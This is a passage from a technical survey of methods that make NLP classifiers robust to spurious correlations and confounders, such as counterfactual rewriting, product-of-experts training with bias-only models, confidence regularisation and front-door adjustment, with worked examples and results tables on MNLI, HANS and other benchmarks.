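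The second stage also includes a causal term, which is meant to reward features that are both necessary and sufficient for the prediction. Zhou and Zhu assess this by deleting each feature in turn. Pearl's lower bound on the probability that a feature is necessary and sufficient is the probability of the correct label with the feature minus its probability without the feature. Zhou and Zhu's printed formula instead subtracts the probability of a wrong label without the feature, so a feature whose removal changes nothing could get the highest score. This may be a misprint, but it leaves the purpose of the term in doubt.

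| Worst-group accuracy | CivilComments | MNLI | Yelp, planted style | Beer reviews, planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Best rival without recorded groups | 69.3% | 73.4% | 85.8% | 92.0% |
| Zhou and Zhu's method | 70.7% | 75.2% | 88.7% | 93.0% |

The Yelp reviews imitate Shakespeare or Hemingway depending on their rating. On this dataset, the weights alone improved on standard fine-tuning by 0.7 points, the correlation penalty alone by 1.6, and all the parts together by 3.7. Replacing the weights with those of two earlier methods raised or lowered the result by less than half a point, so the weighting formula matters little.

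Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment with only one random seed, and their leads over the best competing method range from 1.0 to 2.9 points. One competing method, Just Train Twice, retrains a model with extra copies of the training examples that a first model got wrong. Zhou and Zhu list its MNLI score as 72.6%, a figure taken from an earlier paper, but Idrissi and colleagues measured 67.5%. Since two implementations of the same method can differ by five points, a two-point lead on one run is weak evidence.

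### Rewriting the words that decide the label

A practitioner can also break the correlation by adding new texts. One way is to copy a text, change only the part that determines its label, and reverse the label. For example, replacing "boring" with "interesting" in the negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" makes it positive. In this pair, the word "free" appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict either.

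Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automate this for sentiment:

1. Train a classifier and list the words with large coefficients.
2. For each word, search for a sentence with the opposite label whose remaining words are nearly the same. If "This was an amazing book" is positive and "This was a boring book" is negative, "amazing" probably determines the label.
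3. Replace every such word with an antonym from a dictionary, reverse the label and add the new text to the training data.

The search was precise but found few words. It selected 32 words for film reviews, 27 of which human annotators judged correct. The annotators themselves marked more than 280 words.

Wang and Culotta tested the classifiers on reviews that people had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. Any correlation between the unchanged words and sentiment is therefore reversed in the edited reviews. The table lists accuracy on the original test reviews, then on the edited ones.

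| Training data | Film reviews | Single sentences from film reviews | Kindle book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 81.6%, 61.5% | 71.1%, 60.5% | 88.8%, 51.4% |
| With automatic rewrites | 74.2%, 74.4% | 68.5%, 66.0% | 86.6%, 62.4% |
| With automatic rewrites of human-marked words | 77.3%, 85.7% | 68.5%, 72.6% | 75.2%, 72.0% |
| With human rewrites | 81.8%, 86.9% | 70.5%, 76.2% | Not available |

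Without augmentation, accuracy was 10 to 37 points lower on the edited reviews than on the originals. Wang and Culotta report gains of 12 to 25 points on the edited reviews, but gains that large required people to mark the words or write the new reviews. The fully automatic version gained 12.9, 5.5 and 11.0 points. Marking words takes much less work than rewriting reviews, and the benefit levelled off after about 100 marked words.

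Accuracy on the original reviews usually fell, by as much as 13.6 points for the Kindle reviews with human-marked words. Losing a useful shortcut explains part of the drop, but human rewrites barely reduced accuracy on the original film reviews, so clumsy or wrongly labelled substitutions probably explain much of the rest. The edited test reviews differ from the originals in the same way as the added training texts do, which gives augmentation an advantage on the edited reviews. The classifiers were logistic regressions and, in a second set of experiments with similar results, LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. The size of the gain may not carry over to a fine-tuned transformer, which already represents many antonyms before it is trained on labels.

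### Rewriting the spurious part

The alternative is to change the spurious part of each example and keep the label. In the running example, a script can copy every review and swap the tag in the copy. The resulting 20,000 reviews have the same number of positive labels with each tag, so no review needs a large weight. This method is harder to apply when the spurious part is an author's style.

Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier trained on hospital notes can learn to recognise the caregiver's style instead of the condition. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding versions of each note to the training data as other caregivers would have written it. A language model can generate these versions, but if it imitates a caregiver who mostly sees patients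 with high blood pressure and always records it, it may invent readings for other patients.

Feder and colleagues therefore use medications, laboratory results and other records to match similar patients. They assume that among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any given caregiver would have written. They then estimate the missing notes in one of two ways:

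- For hospital notes, they work with vectors. To estimate the discharge summary that caregiver B would have written for a patient, they find a similar patient with the same initial caregiver whose summary B did write. They measure how the second patient's vector changed between an earlier note and the summary, and add that change to the vector of the first patient's earlier note.
- For restaurant reviews, they give a language model a review and some matched examples, and prompt it to rewrite the review in their style.

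Rewriting can need less data than reweighting. In Feder and colleagues' error bound for reweighting, the number of examples needed grows with the dependence between label and confounder. The usual measure of this increase is the mean squared weight, which is 10,000/3,600 = 2.8 in the running example. The bound for rewriting does not have this factor, but it has a term for the average distance between the rewritten texts and the texts that the other caregivers would have produced. This term does not shrink as the dataset grows.

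On restaurant reviews, they created a correlation of 0.72 between the rating and whether a review mentioned food, and trained logistic regressions.

| Training method | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy with the created correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Extra reviews from a language model, without matching | 80% | 62% |
| Rewriting with matched examples | 84% | 75% |

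Just adding machine-written reviews made both scores worse, so the gain from rewriting depends on breaking the right correlation. They also fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, to identify clinical conditions in hospital notes, and tested it on notes from other hospitals. Their method improved precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. Reweighting, an MMD penalty and group DRO helped less. But hospitals differ in other ways besides their caregivers' styles, so this test does not isolate the confounder.

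In a simulation, Feder and colleagues deliberately made incomplete rewrites. Reweighting did better than rewriting only when the rewrites were very poor. With a strong correlation, rewrites that made about a fifth of the required change still did better than reweighting.

In *Causal-Debias*, Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to social stereotypes. They debias the model during fine-tuning because stereotypes that earlier methods removed from a pretrained model can return at that stage. They intervene on the words that identify demographic groups, because they think these words should have little effect on the task, and add an invariant-risk loss, which favours representations for which the same final classifier works best in every group. On three tasks, the method reduced stereotypical associations with little effect on task performance. The experiments did not test robustness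 to confounding shift.

### Letting a language model find and rewrite the shortcut

In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025) automate both the search for spurious features and the rewriting. Their method, ICD, aims to ensure that knowing a spurious feature B does not reduce uncertainty about the answer Y. This means zero information gain, H(Y) − H(Y|B) = 0, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The weights produce the same independence. ICD also makes all answers equally common for each value of B.

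ICD first fine-tunes a model on the original data and uses an existing procedure to identify features that model wrongly relies on. These features were word overlap for inference and paraphrase, negation words for sentiment, and the fame of a person or place for question answering. ICD then calculates the smallest number of texts to rewrite. In the running example, it would have to change the tag on 4,000 reviews. The language model rewrites the texts, with up to three attempts for each. For instance, it can add a negation to a favourable film review by replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget".

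Sun and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the data, which included 10,000 examples from each of five datasets. They then fine-tuned Llama and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the rewritten data with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives accuracy after standard fine-tuning and after ICD, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | Relation to the training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
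|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | Same dataset | 84.3 → 83.8 | 76.2 → 75.7 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | Same dataset | 86.3 → 85.7 | 87.0 → 86.5 |
| SNLI (inference) | Transfer | 71.2 → 75.2 | 63.6 → 65.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | Transfer | 75.3 → 77.4 | 73.4 → 75.4 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | Transfer | 95.4 → 95.5 | 95.4 → 95.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions) | Transfer | 86.6 → 87.0 | 84.9 → 85.2 |
| HANS (inference) | Challenge set | 69.4 → 72.3 | 65.5 → 67.0 |
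| PAWS (paraphrase) | Challenge set | 62.2 → 65.3 | 57.1 → 60.5 |

The gains are consistent but modest, and nearly all of them come from the two tasks where ICD changed word overlap. Those gains are well above the standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, while the changes in sentiment and question answering are only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The improved PAWS scores are still weak, about what a model would get by never answering "paraphrase". Razor, a rival method, also rewrites training texts but did worse than ICD on SNLI, HANS and PAWS, so rewriting alone probably does not explain the improvement. Gemma's gains suggest that one model can clean data for another.

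ICD rewrites only the most prominent feature for each task, although its search lists others, such as similarity of topic. The search also requires tasks with a standard answer, which excludes open-ended conversation. Rewriting can also introduce a new shortcut. In the running example, if a language model rewrites only positive reviews, the model's style becomes a new clue to the label, even though changing the tag on 4,000 positive reviews satisfies the criterion just as well as changing it on 2,000 reviews of each label. Rewriting the same share of each label, including some texts whose spurious feature is left unchanged, reduces this risk.

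### Requirements and signs of failure

| Method | What it needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The label and confounder of each training text | Accuracy on rare groups approaches 100% in training but declines in validation |
| Subsampling | The label and confounder of each training text | Accuracy falls on common groups too, and changes with the sample kept |
| Group DRO | The group of each training text | One group keeps most of the weight while its loss stays high, often because of wrong or ambiguous labels |
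| Zhou and Zhu | Labels only, plus groups in the validation set | In a hand-checked sample, the first model's errors contain no more counterexamples to the shortcut than its correct predictions do |
| Wang and Culotta | Labels and antonyms, preferably with human-marked words | Readers disagree with the reversed labels, and accuracy on original texts drops sharply |
| Feder and colleagues | The confounder and the records that influenced it | A classifier can distinguish rewritten texts from real ones by the same author with similar records |
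| *Causal-Debias* | Words that identify each demographic group | Stereotypes persist where a text indicates the group in other ways |
| Sun and colleagues | Standard answers and a reliable check on each rewritten feature | A classifier can predict the label from whether a text was rewritten |

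## Training alongside a model that sees only the bias

If a second, deliberately limited model already supplies a shortcut during training, the main model gains little from learning it. A practitioner can therefore leave the training data unchanged, teach the shortcut to the second model, and discard that model before deployment.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed this method at about the same time. It has four steps:

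1. Train a bias-only model on features that should not settle the label by themselves. For reviews, this could be the source tag. For natural language inference, Clark and colleagues used five measures of how closely the second sentence's words match the first's.
2. Freeze the bias-only model. For each training text, add its log-probability for each label to the main model's, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one: p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), where p is the main model's prediction and b the bias-only model's.
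3. Compute the usual loss on p̂, and update only the main model.
4. At test time, use p alone.

Adding log-probabilities amounts to multiplying probabilities, so researchers call the combination a product of experts.

### The running example in log-odds

The source tag shifts the log-odds of a positive label, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2.20 in either direction, and the wording shifts them by 1.39. For a review with positive wording and a negative tag, the total is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, or a probability of 0.31, as in the training data.

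The bias-only model supplies the −2.20, so to match the training data the main model has to supply the remaining 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.80. With a positive tag, the total is 3.58, of which the bias-only model supplies 2.20 and the main model must again supply 1.39. Without the bias-only model, the main model predicts 0.80 whichever tag the review carries.

This resembles including a confounder in a regression and leaving its term out of the prediction. But a regression fits all its coefficients together, while here the bias-only model is trained first and the main model fits what remains, which He and colleagues call the residual. Because the tag's contribution is fixed in advance, the weight on words that reveal the source no longer depends on the size of the source feature, as it did in back-door adjustment. The bias-only model already accounts for the full 2.20,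 so the best main model gives those words no weight.

The method also changes how much each review affects training. A positive review pushes the main model's log-odds up in proportion to 1 − p̂. At the start, when the main model favours neither label, the push is 0.1 if the tag is positive and 0.9 if it is negative. Reweighting gives the same nine-to-one ratio, with weights of 5 and 0.56. If the tag were right in every training review, a bias-only model could predict every label with near certainty, and the main model would have almost nothing to learn from.

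### When the clues are not independent

The log-odds add up exactly only if the tag and the rest of the text are independent given the label. Writing t for the tag and r for the rest, Bayes' rule then gives

p(y|t,r) ∝ p(y|r) p(y|t) / p(y).

Clark and colleagues omit the last factor for MNLI because its three labels are about equally common. When a dataset's labels are not, the bias-only model also learns the label proportions, and the main model predicts as if all labels were equally common. Adding log p(y) to the main model's output corrects this.

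The independence condition fails if, for example, the tag is 90% reliable in long reviews but random in short ones, and a fifth of the reviews are short. The tag is then 82% reliable overall, so a bias-only model that sees only the tag contributes 1.52 toward the tag's label in every review. In a short review with positive wording and a positive tag, the correct total is 1.39, so the main model has to contribute 1.39 − 1.52 = −0.13. Used alone, the main model labels this review "negative", because it has learned to treat the tag in short reviews as evidence for the opposite label.

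Clark and colleagues produced the same failure on MNLI. They put a token before the second sentence of each pair and varied how it related to the label. In the table's last version, the token was 90% reliable in four fifths of the pairs and random in the rest, and a marker at the end of the sentence showed which case applied. The bias-only model saw only the first token. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network, an older design than BERT, on test data where the token was random.

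| Training method | Token right 80% of the time | Token right 3% of the time | Reliability depends on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting by 1 − b | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Standard, with a random token in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting here multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. It did badly in the second version because the token ruled out only one of three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every pair, so the weights were nearly equal.

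In the third version, where the marker showed that the token was random, the product-of-experts model gave the label named by the token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it a third. Learned-mixin addresses this by training the main model to decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

where g(x) is a positive number computed from the main model's last layer. On the same task, g fell to almost zero when the token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise.

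However, the main model can set g close to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on the entropy of the bias-only part, which forces that part to favour some labels over others. On a question-answering test with distracting sentences, the penalty raised the average g from 0.13 to 5.16 and the F1 score from 42.3 to 51.8, but they used the test set to choose the penalty's strength.

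### Lowering confidence instead of removing examples

A product of experts learns little from examples that the bias-only model already gets right, which in effect shrinks the training set. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, propose confidence regularisation, which uses every example but makes the model less certain about those that the shortcut can solve:

1. Fine-tune a copy of BERT, called the teacher, in the standard way.
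2. For each training example, let β be the probability that the bias-only model gives the correct label.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescale them to sum to one. When β is near 1, all labels become about equally likely. When β is near 0, the teacher's prediction hardly changes.
4. Train the main model to reproduce these softened predictions instead of the original labels.

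Softening never changes which label the teacher ranks first, so the method depends on what the teacher has learned. Suppose the teacher in the running example gives the best prediction for each combination of clues. For positive wording with a negative tag, it predicts a 0.31 probability of a positive label, and the softened targets average 0.43, so the main model would still follow the tag.

The result changes if the teacher has memorised its training labels and gives each one a probability of 99%. The 400 positive reviews with this combination then keep a target of 0.98, while the target for the 900 negative ones rises from 0.01 to 0.39. The average target is 0.57, so a main model that doesn't memorise individual reviews follows the wording. Memorisation, which undermines reweighting, can therefore help confidence regularisation.

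### Letting a weak model find the shortcut

These methods require someone to know the shortcut and build a model of it. Another option is to use a model too small, or trained on too little data, to learn much besides shortcuts.

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), the weak model is BERT itself, fine-tuned on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes. The idea came from an experiment with planted labels, in which BERT relied almost completely on the planted clue early in training. Utama et al. choose the sample size and number of passes so that the weak model gets 60% to 70% of unseen training examples right and makes more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. Of ten such models, one learned nothing, and the others were consistently better on pairs that known shortcuts could solve.

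Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the model's size instead. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, which has 4 million weights compared with 110 million in BERT-base, on all of MNLI, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then read 1,000 training examples that it had got wrong with high confidence. Most of these errors fit the two best-known MNLI shortcuts, which the model had learned without either being specified in advance. In 43% of the examples, it had predicted contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared many words.

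Debiasing a model against one shortcut can lower its accuracy on data with other shortcuts. Utama and colleagues trained on MNLI with confidence regularisation and tested on four other inference datasets. With a bias-only model for word overlap, accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two datasets and fell by 0.5 and 0.6 points on the other two. With a bias-only model whose shortcuts were not specified in advance, accuracy rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

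### BERT's scores on MNLI and HANS

The table lists results from 2019 and 2020 with BERT-base. It compares each method with standard fine-tuning results from the same paper. On HANS, a model that always follows the word-overlap shortcut scores 50%.

| Method | Bias-only model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by 1 − b | Word overlap | 84.2 → 83.5 | 62.4 → 69.2 | Clark and colleagues |
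| Product of experts | Word overlap | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 | Clark and colleagues |
| Learned-mixin | Word overlap | 84.2 → 84.3 | 62.4 → 64.0 | Clark and colleagues |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | Word overlap | 84.2 → 84.0 | 62.4 → 66.2 | Clark and colleagues |
| Confidence regularisation | Word overlap | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | Utama and colleagues |
| Product of experts | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 | Utama and colleagues |
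| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 84.5 → 83.9 | 61.5 → 67.7 | Utama and colleagues |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 | Sanh and colleagues |
| Product of experts plus the usual loss | TinyBERT | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 | Sanh and colleagues |

Most methods score between 66% and 69% on HANS, so they differ more in how much MNLI accuracy they lose. Learned-mixin, the most flexible method, gained the least, and Clark and colleagues got their best score from simple reweighting. They saw large variation between runs and suspect that combining two models made it worse.

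The evidence for confidence regularisation is that it keeps its accuracy on ordinary data, whereas a product of experts in the same set-up reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. *Mind the Trade-off* reports a 7-point HANS gain from confidence regularisation in its abstract, although the scores in its table differ by 8. Some of this gain has little to do with the shortcut, because training a second BERT on the teacher's unsoftened predictions, without a bias-only model, already raised the HANS score to 64.4%.

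He et al. found another gain that the removal of word overlap cannot fully explain. They report F1 scores for each part of HANS, which are not directly comparable with the results in the table. On non-entailed pairs that shared the same words in a different order, standard BERT scored 7.8. A product of experts with an overlap model raised this to 70.9. Replacing the overlap model with one that read only the second sentence, and so could not detect overlap, raised it to 79.8. The overlap model did better on the other two kinds of pair, but the result on reordered pairs suggests that concentrating on harder examples helps even when the bias-only model misses the relevant shortcut.

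### When the bias-only model is right for good reasons

The main model tends to learn less of whatever the bias-only model learns, including real evidence about the label. He et al. tried a bias-only model that summed the word embeddings in each sentence and ignored word order. It was 66.1% accurate on MNLI, partly because word meanings do matter for inference. Training with this model in a product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 82.1%, but lowered the accuracy of a simpler network, which compares words without using their order, from 72.2% to 56.3%. The simpler network's accuracy fell further because the bias-only model had already accounted for most of what that network could learn.

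Sanh and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they used larger weak models. With a weak model of 41 million weights, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS but only 3% on the entailed half. It scored 28% on MNLI, below the one-third expected from guessing. It had apparently learned the shortcut in reverse, treating high overlap as a sign that the first sentence does not entail the second.

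An overconfident bias-only model can cause such a reversal. Suppose the tag in the running example is right 90% of the time, but the bias-only model assigns 99% probability to the label the tag indicates. It then contributes 4.60 to the log-odds instead of 2.20. For positive wording and a positive tag, the main model has to contribute 3.58 − 4.60, or about −1.0, so on its own it predicts "negative". It always predicts the opposite of the tag, so it scores 10% on data like the training set and 90% when the correlation reverses.

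A practitioner should therefore check the bias-only model's confidence against its accuracy on held-out examples before using it, especially if the model is self-found, because training on 2,000 examples deliberately makes such models overconfident. Utama and colleagues reduce the resulting loss of accuracy by gradually flattening the weak model's predictions during training. This recovered 1.2 points on MNLI for the product of experts but lowered its HANS score from 68.5% to 66.8%. When they flattened the predictions completely by the end of training on Quora question pairs, the main model started using its original shortcut again.

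The trade-off is difficult when a shortcut is common, as in the Quora data, where word overlap alone solves almost 80% of the training pairs. Utama and colleagues tested BERT on the Quora part of PAWS.

| Training method | Accuracy on paraphrases | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0% | 19.8% |

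If 31% of the test pairs are paraphrases, as in the whole Quora part of PAWS, these results give overall accuracies of roughly 37%, 56%, 57% and 42%. All are below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

High accuracy does not show that a bias-only model has captured only bias. *DBR* (2025) builds one from the most prominent shortcut words in each text and treats its high accuracy on data like the training set as evidence that it measures shortcuts well. Those few words may also carry real evidence about the label, so it is more informative to check whether the model fails on counterexamples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. He and colleagues' overlap model does fail on them, with an F1 score of zero on non-entailed HANS pairs.

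### Newer and larger models

*UNMASK* repeated the HANS comparison in 2026 with three random seeds. A product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a version that also reweighted groups reached 65.0%, though both varied by more than 4 points between seeds. On non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 10% to 54% when the words were reordered, but only from 1% to 15% when the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first.

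The better of these scores is only 15 points above what a model would get by always following the shortcut. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) points out that a separate bias-only model adds computation to training.

Larger models still use word overlap as a shortcut. Sun and colleagues raised large language models' HANS scores above those from standard fine-tuning by rewriting the training data, so standard fine-tuning had left some of the shortcut in place. *C2PO* (2025) reports that language models trained on human preferences, including with direct preference optimisation (which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones), scored above 60% to 80% on MNLI but only about 50% on HANS. These results do not show whether a bias-only model would help larger models.

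Larger models may also need protection from several shortcuts at once. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested three models on sets that combine three or five biases. The models scored much lower on these sets than on HANS, and lowest with five biases. Larger models generally did better, but even one with about 200 billion weights did poorly. Existing debiasing methods for prompted models helped, but performance with five biases was still poor. A bias-only model built for word overlap would not address the other four biases. One that finds shortcuts unaided might cover several, but it is also more likely to learn real evidence along with them.

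## Adjusting when the confounder is not recorded

A practitioner who can name the confounder can use a separate classifier to predict its missing values, then use those predictions in back-door adjustment. Otherwise, the practitioner can try to work around the confounder by making stronger assumptions about how the text produces the label.

### Predicting the missing values

Landeiro and Culotta test the first approach in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*. They train a classifier for the confounder on a second dataset that records it, use that classifier to fill in the missing values, and then adjust as usual. The second dataset can cover different people, which makes it easier to collect. For example, researchers studying ethnicity have searched for users who state their ethnicity in their profiles.

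Errors in the predictions weaken the adjustment. In the running example, suppose nobody recorded the website, and a classifier identifies it correctly for 80% of reviews, with errors unrelated to the label. The real website matches the label in 90% of reviews, but the predicted one matches it in only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The correlation with the label therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.48, which statisticians call attenuation bias. As a result, the words that reveal the real website keep too much weight, and they may be better evidence of the website than the prediction is.

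Landeiro and Culotta measured this effect by corrupting the recorded genders in their Twitter location task. With correct genders, adjustment raised F1 on shifted data from 0.79 to 0.85. A more robust model has a lower standard deviation of F1 across shifts. This standard deviation was 0.028 with correct genders, 0.052 with 10% of them wrong and 0.062 with 20% wrong.

One remedy is to keep only the training examples whose predicted gender is fairly certain. This discards a lot of data; at a confidence threshold of 0.9, about half the examples remained.

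The other remedy, correlation matching, keeps every example and changes some of the predictions:

1. Estimate the variance of the prediction errors, Vₑ, by cross-validation on the second dataset.
2. Subtract it from the variance of the predictions to estimate the variance of the true confounder, V_z.
3. Estimate the true correlation between confounder and label as r = r′ √(1 + Vₑ/V_z), where r′ is the correlation with the predicted values.
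4. Change predicted values one at a time until their correlation with the label is close to r.

In the running example, Vₑ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the predictions have a variance of 0.25, so V_z is 0.09. The formula gives 0.48 × √(1 + 0.16/0.09) = 0.80, which is the true correlation. To reach it, the practitioner has to change 1,600 of the 2,600 predictions that disagree with the label. Because 1,800 of those 2,600 are wrong, even choosing the 1,600 at random would raise the accuracy of the predicted websites from 80% to 86%.

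This explains why matching also improved the gender predictions, whose F1 score rose from 0.77 to 0.90 when the true correlation was 0.8. Landeiro and Culotta say they first change the values most likely to be wrong, but the algorithm in their paper starts with the most confident predictions, so one of the two is presumably a mistake.

The table shows how robust the location classifier was as the gender classifier was made progressively worse. The figures are again standard deviations of F1 across shifts.

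| F1 of the gender classifier | Uncorrected predictions | Confident predictions only | Correlation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

With the best gender classifier, matching raised the location classifier's F1 by 10 to 15 points under the largest shifts. That was close to the result with recorded genders, even though about a fifth of the predicted genders were wrong. When the gender classifier's F1 was below about 0.65, matching did more harm than good. The correction formula suggests a reason, because it magnifies any error in the estimates along with the observed correlation. If the two values of the confounder are equally common, it multiplies the correlation by 1.7 when predictions are 80% accurate, by 5 at 60% and by 10 at 55%.

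On a second task, predicting whether Twitter users smoke, matching performed nearly as well as adjustment with recorded genders over much of the range. When the correlation did not change, both scored about 5 points below the other methods.

Predicting the confounder from the same text also creates an overlap problem. Before correction, the text determines the predicted gender, so the same text never appears with both values. The adjustment therefore depends on the form of the model, as it does when a text reveals its source. These experiments used logistic regression on the presence of words, so they do not show whether the corrections would work when fine-tuning a transformer.

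### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment doesn't require researchers to measure or even identify the confounder. The survey *Domain Generalization* (2022) recommends it for confounders that researchers cannot identify or whose distributions are hard to model. The method requires a mediator, a variable M that carries the whole effect of X on Y (X → M → Y). The confounder may affect X and Y, but it must not affect M except through X.

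Suppose half of a shop's reviews are detailed. Readers learn something new from 80% of the detailed reviews and 20% of the short ones. The baseline chance of a helpful vote is 10%. It rises by 40 percentage points if the reader learns something, and by another 40 if the review is about a hobby product, because hobbyists vote more. Hobby products account for 90% of the detailed reviews and 10% of the short ones, but nobody recorded the product type. The table shows how often readers vote each kind of review helpful.

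| Review | Reader learned something | Reader learned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 86% | 46% |
| Short | 54% | 14% |
| Average | 70% | 30% |

Overall, 78% of detailed reviews and 22% of short ones get a vote, a difference of 56 points. Much of this difference comes from hobbyists. The averages in the last row remove their influence by weighting detailed and short reviews equally in each column. Using these averages, making a review detailed gives it a 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% chance of a vote, compared with 38% for a short one. The true effect of detail is therefore 24 points, which we calculated without using the type of product.

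In general,

p(y|do(x)) = Σₘ p(m|x) Σₓ′ p(y|m,x′) p(x′),

where x′ runs over all the texts in the data. The inner sum is a back-door adjustment for the effect of M on Y, with X as the recorded confounder. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* therefore describes the method as two consecutive back-door adjustments. In the neural networks that the survey covers, the mediator is an intermediate feature of the model. Averaging over every training example is slow, so one method for images groups the examples into clusters first.

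Finding a valid mediator is the hard part. *Causal Prompting* (2024) uses the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. To treat it as a valid mediator, the paper leaves any confounder that affects the reasoning out of its causal graph. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the chain of thought is not a valid mediator when other observed variables interact with it, and proposes a version of the adjustment that conditions on those variables.

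A hidden feature of a network has a different weakness, because the network computes it from the text and a given text therefore always has the same feature value. The formula requires p(y|m,x′), the label's probability when one text's feature value m occurs with a different text x′, but the data contain no such example.

### Why Causal Fine-Tuning needs more than the basic graph

Causal Fine-Tuning (CFT) builds a mediator while fine-tuning a language model. It needs no record of the confounder and no data from a second environment. Yu and colleagues published it at ICML in 2026, after earlier versions that included *Attuned to Change* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

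They want to predict with p(y|do(x)), but the data cannot determine it under their basic graph, in which the text affects the label and a hidden confounder U affects both.

Suppose a clue in the text is positive half the time and agrees with the label 90% of the time. If the clue causes the label and the unrecorded confounder U has no influence, setting the clue to "positive" makes a positive label 90% likely. If U causes both and the clue has no effect, the probability stays at 50%. Both explanations produce the same data, so collecting more examples cannot show which probability is correct.

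An alternative would be to train for the worst shift that seems plausible. Yu and colleagues reject this because nobody can learn the values or meaning of U from the data, and so nobody can tell which shifts are small enough to be plausible. This training would also be too cautious if the relation between U and the text hardly changed.

They instead divide the text into parts and make assumptions about each:

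- R₀ is the vector that the frozen pretrained model computes for the text.
- R₁ is the vector that the fine-tuned model computes for it.
- Φ stands for low-level features, such as the embeddings of individual words before the network has considered their context.
- C is the stable meaning of the text. It affects R₀, R₁ and the label.
- S₀ and S₁ are spurious features. S₀ affects only R₀, and S₁ affects only R₁. A new environment changes only S₁.

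Φ affects the label only through C, which makes C the mediator. One hidden confounder may affect both Φ and the label, and another may affect both Φ and R₁. Yu and colleagues compare the way Φ produces C to the way small-scale particle motion produces temperature, a large-scale property.

In this graph the environment has no effect on the label, yet an ordinary classifier still fails when the environment changes. A classifier that uses both Φ and R₁ conditions on two colliders. This links the environment to the label through S₁, R₁, the two hidden confounders and Φ, as controlling for helpfulness linked tone and detail in the shop example.

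### Finding the stable part

Yu and colleagues rely on a 2021 theorem by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues to recover C. The theorem concerns data with two views of the same thing. For example, if two photographs show one object under different lighting, whatever they have in common describes the object. A network that extracts the same vector from both views recovers the shared content under certain conditions, including that the views can be inverted to what produced them. In CFT, R₀ and R₁ are the two views and C is what they share.

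The theorem guarantees that a spurious feature is removed only if it appears in just one of the two views. The graph meets this condition by assuming that S₀ and S₁ are independent, but a source tag in the text is input to both models. Frozen BERT clearly encodes the tag, since a linear layer trained on its output scored almost what the tag alone would score. The two views therefore share the tag, and aligning them does not train the network to exclude it from C.

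### The adjustment formula

Once C is known, Yu and colleagues prove that

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|Φ′,c) p(Φ′|x′) p(x′),

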